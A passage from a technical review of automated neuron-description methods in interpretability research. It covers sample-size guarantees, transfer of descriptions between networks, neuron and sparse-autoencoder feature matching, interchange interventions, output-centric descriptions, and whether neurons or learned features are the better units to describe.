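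The required sample grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. Going from 1,105 concepts to 12 billion formulas requires only about 2.5 times as much data, so testing a large set of descriptions can still be feasible. But the average IoU differs by only 0.040 between formulas of one and ten concepts, and an error of 0.05 could hide that entire difference. The last column is therefore more relevant for these formulas.

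Image datasets contain millions of pixels, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so the effective sample is much smaller. In the sentence network, IoU continued to rise as formulas grew beyond 30 concepts. With about 4,000 word concepts, formulas of that length would need roughly 57,000 inputs to guarantee an error of at most 0.05, and Mu and Andreas had 10,000 sentence pairs. Their longest formulas could still be right. The guarantee holds for any set of candidates and ignores similarities between them, so smaller samples may be enough in practice.

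Adding conditions with AND also makes a description harder to test, because fewer inputs fit it. Measuring a description's precision to within 0.05 takes about 740 inputs that fit it. If only one photograph in 1,000 fits, finding that many takes about 740,000 randomly collected photographs. Generating inputs that fit the description takes much less work, but the guarantee then applies only to inputs like the generated ones.

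Yan and colleagues also measured how much a description depends on the choice of data. Their method resamples the original dataset 100 times, with replacement, and describes the neuron again each time. It then collects the most frequent descriptions until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable descriptions than CLIP-Dissect, which often produced abstract words such as "fostering".

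They prove a lower bound on the chance that this collection contains the correct description, but only if that description is among the candidates and scores higher than every other by a fixed margin. Compositional formulas can easily fail the second condition. The two formulas about flowers and ball pits have the same IoU, so the margin is zero and resampling cannot show which is correct.

### Controls for long descriptions

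The simplest protection against chance fits is to search for a formula on one half of the images and score it on the other. Because the formula is fixed before the test, the statistical guarantee needs to cover only one candidate instead of billions. The two halves should contain different images, since pixels from the same image would share the same coincidences. Clause deletion should also use the second half, where a clause that only fitted noise will add nothing to the score or lower it.

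A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount λ from the score for each concept, and a small change in λ can reverse which description scores higher. With the averages reported by Mu and Andreas, ten-concept formulas beat single labels if λ is 0.004 (0.059 against 0.055) but lose if it is 0.005 (0.049 against 0.054). Adding concepts only while the score on new images keeps rising is less arbitrary.

Random formulas of the same length are an easy baseline to beat, because the search picks the best of a huge number of formulas. A stricter test is to assign each of the neuron's firing masks to a different, randomly chosen image and run the whole search again. Any score from this second search comes from chance and from general patterns, such as sky usually being at the top of a photograph. If ten-concept formulas averaged 0.08 on the shuffled masks, for instance, most of the reported 0.099 would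 be little evidence of what the neurons detect.

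## Can a description be carried from one model to another?

Hernandez and colleagues call MILAN "portable", which can mean several things. One is that MILAN works on networks that were not part of its training, and they tested how well it does. Another is that we can use its descriptions to compare two networks, because it describes both in the same vocabulary. They relied on this when they counted face neurons in models trained on blurred and ordinary photographs. A third is that we can use a description of a neuron in one network to find a matching neuron in another. This is harder, because the second network has to contain such a neuron.

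### Describing unfamiliar networks

MILAN can describe a new network without further training because it receives only images and masks. A describer that reads activations directly needs further training for each network, since the same activation values represent different things in different networks. In *DeVil*, Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) trained a small translator network to turn a vision model's activations into a prompt for a language model. The procedure works with any vision model and can use ordinary captioned photographs as training data, but each new model needs its own translator, which took 24 hours to train on one GPU. Dani and colleagues report that a translator trained on MILAN's annotations agreed with human descriptions more closely than MILAN did.

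The table gives MILAN's results from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. The last column shows scores within a single network, where MILAN was trained on 90 per cent of the neurons and described the other 10 per cent. These scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.52.

| Networks used for training | Networks tested | BERTScore | BERTScore after training on the tested network |
|---|---|---|---|
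| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 | 0.28–0.35 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 | 0.39–0.47 |
| Convolutional networks | Vision transformer | 0.34 | not reported |
| Networks for objects | Networks for scenes | 0.30 | 0.28–0.52 |
| Networks for scenes | Networks for objects | 0.33 | 0.35–0.49 |
| Classifiers | Image generator | 0.34 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Image generator | Classifiers | 0.27 | 0.28–0.47 |

Hernandez and colleagues consider the transfer from the image generator to classifiers the hardest because it has the lowest score. But classifier neurons score lower than generator neurons even when MILAN has trained on the same classifiers. Compared with the last column, the score drops more in the transfer from classifiers to the generator, by about 0.17 rather than 0.10.

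A varied training set makes up for most of the loss. When MILAN was trained on all the networks except the one tested, its scores on three of the four classifiers were within 0.03 of its scores when trained on the tested network itself. However, the varied training sets were larger and always included a network with the same architecture, trained on other photographs.

BERTScore measures agreement with human wording, so these results don't show that the descriptions predict the neurons' activations. In the 2025 comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, MILAN's descriptions predicted activations poorly on a ResNet-50 and even worse on a vision transformer. Describe-and-Dissect also did worse on the transformer, even though it needs no annotated neurons, while MAIA did about equally well on both. A method that doesn't learn from particular networks can still do worse on some of them, although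 the transformer's neurons may also be harder to describe.

### Comparing networks in one vocabulary

Comparing the number of face neurons in two networks is fair only if the describer, probing dataset and firing threshold are the same for both. Even then, the counts don't show whether individual neurons in the two networks respond to the same features. Each network might have ten neurons described as "faces", but one network's neurons might respond to eyes and the other's to the outline of a head.

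Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared language models of different sizes using only five categories of text. They took the neurons in each Pythia model that had a match in another family of models, and sorted the 20 contexts that activated each neuron most strongly into these categories. In larger models, more of these contexts were code or mathematics, relative to how common such text was in the dataset. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of texts, so the difference did not arise because larger models had seen more code. The finding describes whole networks, and it doesn't require any neuron in one Pythia model to correspond to a neuron in another.

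### Do different networks contain matching neurons?

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for matching neurons in eight vision models, including classifiers and image generators. The method takes 1,600 images from a generator, runs them through a second model, and enlarges both models' grids of activations to the same size. It then correlates every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, across all images and positions. Two neurons match if each is among the other's five most correlated neurons.

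About 50 shared concepts typically emerged, such as a person's head, a fish, the colour red and the contours of objects. They were counted after merging neurons that respond alike, so the count doesn't give the share of neurons that have a match.

Correlation can also match neurons that both fire when the concept they seem to detect is absent from view. For one concept that looked like a dog's tongue, neurons in two models fired on a photograph where the tongue wasn't visible, at the place where it would normally be. The description "tongue" would be wrong for both neurons, and the match between them would not reveal the error.

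Gurnee and colleagues (2024) studied shared neurons in small GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Dravid and colleagues extended the search to language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They ran pairs of models on about 10 million tokens and required each neuron to be the other's single closest neighbour. The number of matches followed

R = cN^α,

where N is the number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The share of neurons with a match is therefore proportional to N^(α−1), which shrinks as N grows. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Over that range, the formula implies 7 to 15 times as many matches, but a share only 14 to 31 per cent as large as at the start.

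Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for neurons. They assume that the importance of the r-th most useful feature is proportional to r^−β, with β greater than 1, and that a network's total capacity for separating features from one another is proportional to N. The number of features that have a neuron largely to themselves then grows as N^(1/β). The other features share neurons, in combinations that differ between networks. The measured exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2.

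Two neurons can be each other's closest neighbour and still be only weakly correlated, because the matching rule sets no minimum correlation. But untrained networks produced few matches, and the number did not rise systematically with network size, so the rule alone can't explain the trend.

In vision models, the neurons with matches also tended to be simpler to describe. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly and asked whether the images shared one visual feature. As models grew, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" more often for matched neurons and less often for the others. A neuron with a clear description may therefore be more likely than most to have a counterpart in another model.

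### Do sparse-autoencoder features recur?

Even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model can learn different features. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually compare features from different autoencoders by the cosine between their corresponding directions, which is 1 when they point the same way.

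Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, studied two vision models and asked whether removing a feature changes the output as removing its match does.

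| Study | Criterion for a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 52% recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, 10% in at most 5% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 50 million tokens | Both directions select the same counterpart, with both cosines above 0.7 | 29% for one design, 47% for another |
| Li | Closest decoder direction in a one-to-one pairing, and nearly equal effects on the output | 12%, 41% and 70% in three settings |

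These percentages aren't directly comparable, since the models, autoencoders and criteria differ. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two features that similar can still fire on different inputs.

How well features match depends heavily on the amount of training data. With only 5 million tokens, 67 per cent of the features in one design that Ghosh and colleagues tested had the same closest counterpart by both directions, but only 2 per cent also had both cosines above 0.7. A closest counterpart can therefore be a poor match. In one example, a feature for medical words, especially about cancer, in the autoencoder trained on less data had a counterpart whose description was about mathematical expressions and code. In another pair, whose directions were nearly identical, both descriptions were about comparative adjectives and adverbs. Two of the three published pairs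 have the same index number in both autoencoders, which suggests that they shared their starting weights. This may have made matches more common than they would be between independent runs.

Li's criterion is stricter because it compares what the features do. If δ_A is the change in the model's output after removing a feature, and δ_B the change after removing its match, the error is

ε = Σ‖δ_B − δ_A‖² / Σ‖δ_A‖²,

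summed over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. Among pairs with both cosines above 0.7, between 59 and 89 per cent passed, depending on the setting. No pair with a lower cosine passed in these three settings, and neither did any of the 4,608 pairs that Li made by shuffling the matches.

Li predicted the outcome for each pair of features using only how closely their activations agreed across image patches, and was wrong for between 41 and 57 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. This supports checking matches by comparing activations on shared inputs. A neuron description is also a claim about activations on inputs.

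Some features in one autoencoder may have no single counterpart in another, even when both capture the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that rarely recurred occupied similar subspaces in different runs, but each run divided the subspace differently. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had independent directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. The 80 recurred almost every time, and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. A description of one of those 20 could be correct in its own autoencoder but match no single feature in another.

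Combining several features doesn't necessarily solve this. Li tried to reproduce each feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the second autoencoder, but this worked for at most 11 of the low-cosine pairs in any setting. This may be because a weighted sum can reproduce a feature's direction without reproducing when the feature fires.

The wording of a description partly indicates whether its feature will recur. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions of rarely recurring features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with an accuracy of 0.88 using only the descriptions.

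Training one autoencoder on several models at once avoids the need to match features afterwards. Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) did this for vision models with a "universal" sparse autoencoder, and crosscoders apply a similar idea to several layers or models. One description can then apply to the same feature in every model. But because the training aligns the features, the alignment is weaker evidence that each model would yield the same feature on its own.

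### The same words for different neurons

Suppose a describer sees the three photographs that activate a neuron most strongly. Network A has a neuron, A1, that fires on grass near animals. Network B has a neuron, B1, that responds almost the same way as A1, and another, B2, that fires on any grass. The table gives the three neurons' activations on the same eight photographs.

| Photograph | A1 | B1 | B2 |
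|---|---|---|---|
| Cows in a field | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Sheep on a grassy hillside | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Dog on a lawn | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Empty lawn | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Golf course | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Cow on a road | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Beach | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| City street | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Description** | grass near animals | animals outdoors | grass near animals |

All three neurons have the same top three photographs, so the describer has almost no basis for distinguishing them. It gives A1 the same description as B2, although their activations have a correlation of only 0.73, and a different description from B1, whose activations have a correlation of 0.98 with A1's. Someone looking for A1's counterpart by searching network B's descriptions for "grass near animals" would therefore find B2 instead of B1.

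Testing A1's description on network B's activations correctly selects B1. If we label the first three photographs 1 and the others 0, the labels have a correlation of 0.97 with B1 and 0.72 with B2. The description "grass" would instead select B2, with a correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.60 for B1. The choice of neuron therefore depends on the clause "near animals".

Dravid and colleagues tested two neurons that fired on JavaScript, only one of which had a match in another model. They used each neuron to select JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages, taking the functions with the highest activations until they had as much text as the collection had in JavaScript. The matched neuron's selection had an F1 score of 0.98. The unmatched neuron's selection scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection, and that neuron seems to have fired on web programming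 more broadly. A describer shown only JavaScript examples could easily have given both neurons the same description. These are only two neurons, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

### A test of retrieval

The matching studies above find pairs of units without using descriptions. A direct test of whether a description carries over would use model A's description to search model B:

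1. Describe a neuron in A using one set of inputs.
2. On a second set, have a scorer that sees only the description and the inputs predict the activations, and rank B's neurons by their correlation with these predictions.
3. On a third set, find the true match by comparing the activations of A's neuron with those of every neuron in B. A true match should be each neuron's closest neighbour and exceed a minimum correlation.
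4. Count how often the true match comes first in the ranking, or among the first ten.

If B has 10,000 neurons, a random ranking would put the match first once in 10,000 attempts on average. Searching with the real activations of A's neuron on the second set gives a practical upper limit, since some matched neurons may respond differently to new inputs.

The test also has to include neurons in A that have no match in B. If only 10 per cent of the tested neurons have a match, a search that always returns a neuron will be wrong for the other 90 per cent, even if it finds every true match. The search therefore needs a minimum score, chosen in advance, below which it returns "no match".

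The accuracy of the description limits what such a search can guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the description's predictions and A's neuron, and m the correlation between A's neuron and its match. The correlation between the predictions and the match must lie between

rm − √((1 − r²)(1 − m²)) and rm + √((1 − r²)(1 − m²)).

With m = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the range is 0.46 to 0.98, so the description must predict the match reasonably well. With r = 0.35, the highest average that Oikarinen and colleagues found for their vision transformer, the range is −0.09 to 0.72. The description might then predict the match no better than chance, even though the two neurons are very similar. A search could still succeed, especially for neurons with better-than-average descriptions.

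### How a shared describer can create false agreement

Using the same describer for both networks can make them look more alike than they are. It may reuse a few general phrases, make the same error or overlook the same kind of pattern in both. A shared probing dataset adds to this. If most of its images of grass also show cows, neurons for grass, cows and farms may all get similar descriptions.

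Rare coincidences also add up in a large network. Suppose matching neurons get the same description 60 per cent of the time and unrelated neurons only 2 per cent of the time. If a neuron has one match among 1,000 neurons in the other network, it would share its description with an average of 0.6 true matches and about 20 unrelated neurons. Only about 3 per cent of the pairs with identical descriptions would then be true matches.

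Li compared names with matches directly, using object categories instead of free text. Li named a feature after a category if objects in that category covered at least half of the feature's activation on two sets of images. The two features shared a name in all 201 named pairs that passed the output test, but also in 29 of the 30 that failed it. A shared name therefore did little to identify features with equal effects. However, over 90 per cent of the features had no name, and the pairs are not independent. In one setting, all 12 named pairs came from three features, so Li draws no conclusion from them.

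A tester can measure false agreement by pairing neurons at random and counting how often their descriptions agree. Pairing neurons that are similar but don't match, such as A1 and B2, gives a stricter baseline. The agreement rate for true matches is informative only if it is well above the rates for both random and similar pairs.

Using different describers for the two networks, with different images, would make shared errors less likely. But two describers can describe the same neuron differently, as Gemini and o4-mini did for the feature described as being about databases. The tester should therefore have both describe the same neurons in one network, and use their rate of agreement as the standard for true matches. A third model, unrelated to either describer, should make the predictions for the search.

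As with description scores, the test needs a control, in this case a copy of model B with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that few features recurred between runs, though the features' descriptions could still get high scores.

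## Does a neuron's description say what the neuron does to the model's output?

A description can perfectly predict when a neuron fires even if the neuron has no effect on the output, as with the neuron in the earlier example that has equal weights for "pasture" and "farmyard". Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish information that a neuron encodes from information that the model uses, following Antverg and Belinkov (2022). Simulation, detection and correlation scores measure only what the neuron encodes.

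Ablation can show that a neuron affects the output, as when Hernandez and colleagues deleted neurons that MILAN had described as responding to text. But it doesn't show that the effect has anything to do with the description. Deleting a neuron described as "years" might make the model worse at sentences about years only because it makes the model worse at every sentence. A more specific test is to give the neuron the activation it would have for a different year and check whether the answer changes to match.

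### Swapping an activation between two prompts

This test is an interchange intervention. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The year after Y is", which a model should complete with the year Y + 1. The model must solve the task perfectly beforehand, so that a wrong answer can only come from the intervention.

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation at a chosen token, such as "2000".
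2. Run the model on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is". It answers "2024".
3. Run the base prompt again, but replace the neuron's activation at the matching token with the recorded one. The rest of the model computes as usual.
4. Check the answer. If it is "2001", the neuron carried the year to the output. If it is still "2024", or anything else, the test fails.

In symbols, the neuron passes for a base prompt b and a source prompt s if

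τ(M_{a←z}(b)) = τ(M(s)),

where z is the recorded activation, M_{a←z} is the model with the neuron a set to z, and τ picks out the answer. The share of prompt pairs that pass is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The test is very hard for a single neuron to pass, because a model may store the same information in many places. As a simplified example, suppose 100 neurons each store the year, and the model rounds their average and adds one. Swapping one neuron changes the average from 2023 to 2022.77, so the answer is still "2024". Swapping half of them gives an answer near 2012, which fits neither prompt. The answer becomes "2001" only after 98 swaps. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the neuron, but it shows that the neuron doesn't control the answer alone.

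### Choosing neurons by their descriptions

Huang and colleagues therefore also swapped groups of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They chose a few concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, that covered 27 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital.

For each concept, they ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to it, then swapped the top 1 to 100 per cent. They compared this ranking with a random one and with one that favoured neurons whose activations were strong on the concept's tokens and weak on others.

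On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the model's answers about as often as editing random neurons, and far less often than editing neurons chosen by activation. The only exception was numbers, where choosing by description did better than choosing at random but still far worse than choosing by activation.

The activation ranking's success shows that relevant neurons existed and that the descriptions did not identify them. However, the comparison slightly favored the activation ranking, which used tokens from the test prompts, while GPT-4 had written its descriptions from unrelated texts.

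In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons with the best correlation accounted for 80 per cent of the effect, but that is still about 1,280 of the 6,400 neurons in each layer of GPT-2 XL. In middle and later layers, swaps changed the answer only when they covered several consecutive layers. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron was enough.

This is good evidence against using GPT-4's neuron descriptions to find what controls an answer in GPT-2 XL. It is weaker evidence about other models, and Huang and colleagues warn against extending their results to new architectures. It also doesn't rule out that single neurons control the output on tasks they didn't test.

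### Small groups of neurons in a newer model

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found much smaller groups in Llama 3.1 8B. Their task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They estimated each neuron's effect on the choice from 300 pairs of sentences, kept the neurons with the largest effects and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then measured

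faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verbs. M is the whole model, C is the model with only the chosen neurons active, and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed. If these three differences are 4.0, 3.8 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.95.

On 40 new pairs for each of four sentence types, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness. Holding those neurons fixed and leaving the others active removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, so a very small share of Llama's neurons can control this behaviour. However, choosing between a singular and a plural verb is simpler than naming a year. The method also picked neurons by their effects, without using descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether descriptions would have led to the same 200.

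### Describing what a neuron promotes

A description can also be about a neuron's effect instead of its inputs. When an MLP neuron fires, it adds a multiple of its output vector v to the residual stream, a running sum that passes from layer to layer. At the end, the model converts this sum into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying this final step directly to v gives

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v),

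where W_U is the matrix that produces the scores. The highest values in w belong to the tokens that the neuron promotes, and the lowest to those it suppresses.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write a description from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens. This method, VocabProj, needs no input text. A second method, TokenChange, sets the unit to a high activation on 32 short random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. Unlike VocabProj, it includes effects that pass through later layers.

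They compared both methods with ordinary descriptions written from a unit's top examples. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model containing the unit continued openings such as "I think" while the unit was held at a high activation, and this was repeated for two random units. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

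Ordinary descriptions did better on the input test and the new ones did better on the output test, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the evidence usually improved results on both tests.

The best methods still scored only about 66 per cent on the output test for units in the residual stream and 45 to 50 per cent for those in MLP layers. A judge who recognised the right texts for a quarter of the units and guessed for the rest would score 50 per cent.

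Output-side descriptions can also reveal what activates a unit. Some sparse-autoencoder features are "dead", meaning they never fire on the texts researchers have tried. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens that such features promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the dead features in the residual stream and 9 per cent of those in MLP layers. Often a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

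### When input and output descriptions disagree

The neuron that fired on "nobody" in Mu and Andreas's sentence network made the answer "contradiction" more likely. A description of its input would differ from a description of its effect, and both would be correct. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a language model feature that fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Explaining the feature requires both descriptions, which fit together in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

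They compared the two kinds of description for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They describe the same thing | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is broader | 23% |
| They have no clear connection | 13% |

A feature's position in the network is part of the explanation. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared the direction each feature reads from with the model's input tokens, and the direction it writes to with the output tokens. They counted a direction as coherent if its ten closest tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and a few tokens stood out clearly from the rest.

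In Llama 3.1 8B, features with coherent input directions were common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Coherent output directions were almost absent at the start, but over half of the features in the last layer had them. Early features mostly recognise tokens and late ones mostly promote them, so there may be little to describe in an early Llama feature's output.

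In two Gemma 2 models, which use the same vectors for input and output tokens, both kinds were most common in the layers at the beginning and the end. On average, about a quarter of Gemma's features had a coherent output direction. This share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers changed little when they varied the thresholds.

They also ablated coherent features and measured the score of the token each one promoted most. The score changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features active at the same place.

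Other features influence the output without promoting any recognisable group of words. Some act through attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Liu and Deng found features whose removal changed what a token attended to far more than removing a comparable feature did, with a median ratio of at least 43 in each test. "Fires on legal clauses" could be true of such a feature, but a reader would not learn from it that the feature redirects attention.

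### Separating one neuron's effects

A neuron can also promote several unrelated groups of words, just as it can fire on several kinds of input. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's weight vector w into parts called vocabulary channels. They look for a direction v that gives extreme scores to a few tokens and ordinary scores to the rest, a property that kurtosis measures. The search minimises

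−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w),

where the last two terms keep v close to the original weights. After finding a channel, the method hides that channel's tokens and searches again, up to 50 times.

To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues inserted a neuron's output vector into a prompt that led the model to put the vector into words. Removing a channel from the vector made that channel's tokens 87 to 90 per cent less frequent in the resulting text. Removing a different channel made those tokens 14 to 24 per cent more frequent on average, though the results varied widely.

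This shows that the parts can be removed separately. It doesn't show what they do in ordinary text, where the neuron fires along with thousands of others. Some of the drop is also expected, because the test counts the tokens that scored highest along the removed direction.

### Seeing the effect in an image

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) strengthen or weaken a sparse-autoencoder feature in a vision model, then use a decoder to turn the changed representation back into an image that shows the feature's effect. This can distinguish features that fire in the same places. For example, one feature may respond to the presence of a pattern on a bird and another to how dense the pattern is, even though nearly the same images activate both most strongly.

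They tested this by having GPT-5.6-Terra predict which of two similar images activated the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy with different evidence about the features of the vision model DINOv3.

| Evidence | North American birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Images with high activations | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
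| Images with high activations, plus reconstructions | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Images with high and low activations | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All of these images, plus reconstructions | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The reconstructions helped a little with birds and cars but lowered accuracy on ImageNet, and images with low activations helped much more. The text descriptions did worst on birds and cars, even though the same model had written them. Although the intervention changes the feature, the test measures only when the feature fires, so a reconstruction can clarify an ordinary neuron description without showing how the neuron affects the model's classification.

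### More features than neurons

Huang and colleagues doubt that single neurons are the right thing to describe, partly because of superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own neuron. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three features.

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
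| Dog faces | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Cupcakes | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Fences | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 2 fires on both dog faces and cupcakes, so it is polysemantic. The layer can still distinguish the two, because the inner product of its activations with the dog-face direction (0.87, 0.5) is 1 for dog faces and about −0.5 for cupcakes or fences. This works as long as the concepts seldom appear together. If all three are present, their activations add up to zero and the layer can't detect any of them.

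With many neurons, the hypothesis says that a layer's activation vector x is a sum of a few active features out of a much larger number:

x = Σ_j a_j f_j,

where f_j is the direction of feature j and most of the strengths a_j are zero. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. Its encoder turns x into a long vector z with few non-zero values, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂. In the standard version, training minimises

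‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

which rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises activity in z. If training succeeds, one feature should fire on dog faces and another on cupcakes, and each needs only a short description.

### The case for learned features

The best evidence for learned features comes from tests on specific concepts. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with transcoder features. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, they found the unit that best detected it. The transcoder feature's top example contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases. For neurons in ordinary models, the share was close to zero.

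Learned features also stay more consistent than neurons at weaker activations. In a test of whether a unit's examples belong together, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the highest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the full range.

The audits of medical bias and hidden objectives described earlier also relied on learned features. That is a practical reason to use such features, although the auditors did not check whether neurons would have worked as well.

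### Evidence against learned features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data that fit the superposition hypothesis exactly. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

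Their second experiment used real activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3. They kept parts of an autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. The table compares a fully trained autoencoder with one whose decoder directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.

| Test | Fully trained | Close to random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
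| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test does measure effects on the output. For example, it edits features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that training found the model's own features.

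However, the decoder could still learn a lot within the 37-degree limit, and the encoder had no such limit. With the decoder completely fixed, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* adds that, for vision models, standard measures of feature interpretability don't correlate with one another. A high score on one of them is therefore a poor reason to prefer a set of learned features over neurons.

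### The case for keeping neurons

Neurons are part of the network, while learned features depend on a second training run that can give different results each time. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features most likely to recur across runs are often "neuron features", transcoder features whose read and write directions both closely match those of a single neuron. The table gives approximate shares, calculated from their counts, for transcoders trained on one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

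| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features that recurred in another run | Other features that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 128,000 | 94% | 5% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

Neuron features were a minority of all features but fired much more often than the others. They accounted for over half of all feature activity in the late layers of many of the 13 public transcoders examined. They were usually rare in early layers, so the finding gives less support for using neurons as units of analysis there. The finding also may not apply to autoencoders trained on the residual stream, which, unlike transcoders, have no layer of neurons to imitate.

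An accurate description of a neuron feature may cover only some of the inputs that activate the matching neuron, because neuron features in the layer examined typically fired about a third as often as their neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced an MLP layer with its few dozen most active neurons. After they trained a small correction to the layer's output, the model's predictions stayed closer to its original predictions than they did with a transcoder, although the transcoder reproduced the layer's activations better. Some of what the transcoder captures may therefore matter little to the output. However, the trained correction weakens the claim that neurons need no second training run.

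Earlier comparisons may also have put neurons at a disadvantage. Arora and colleagues note that previous work used the output of the MLP layer, where each component mixes contributions from many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the groups needed for verb agreement about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method to estimate each neuron's effect, neurons matched sparse-autoencoder features on this task.

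Several methods already write more than one description per neuron, so keeping the neuron as the unit doesn't require a single short description. Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether the concept in each vocabulary channel's description activates the neuron the channel came from. It did for 46 to 71 per cent of channels, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33 to 49 per cent when sparse-autoencoder features supplied the parts. Those autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to explain individual neurons, so the comparison favours the channels. The comparison also covers only which inputs activate the neuron. A similar comparison for the output would have to remove each part while the model writes ordinary text.
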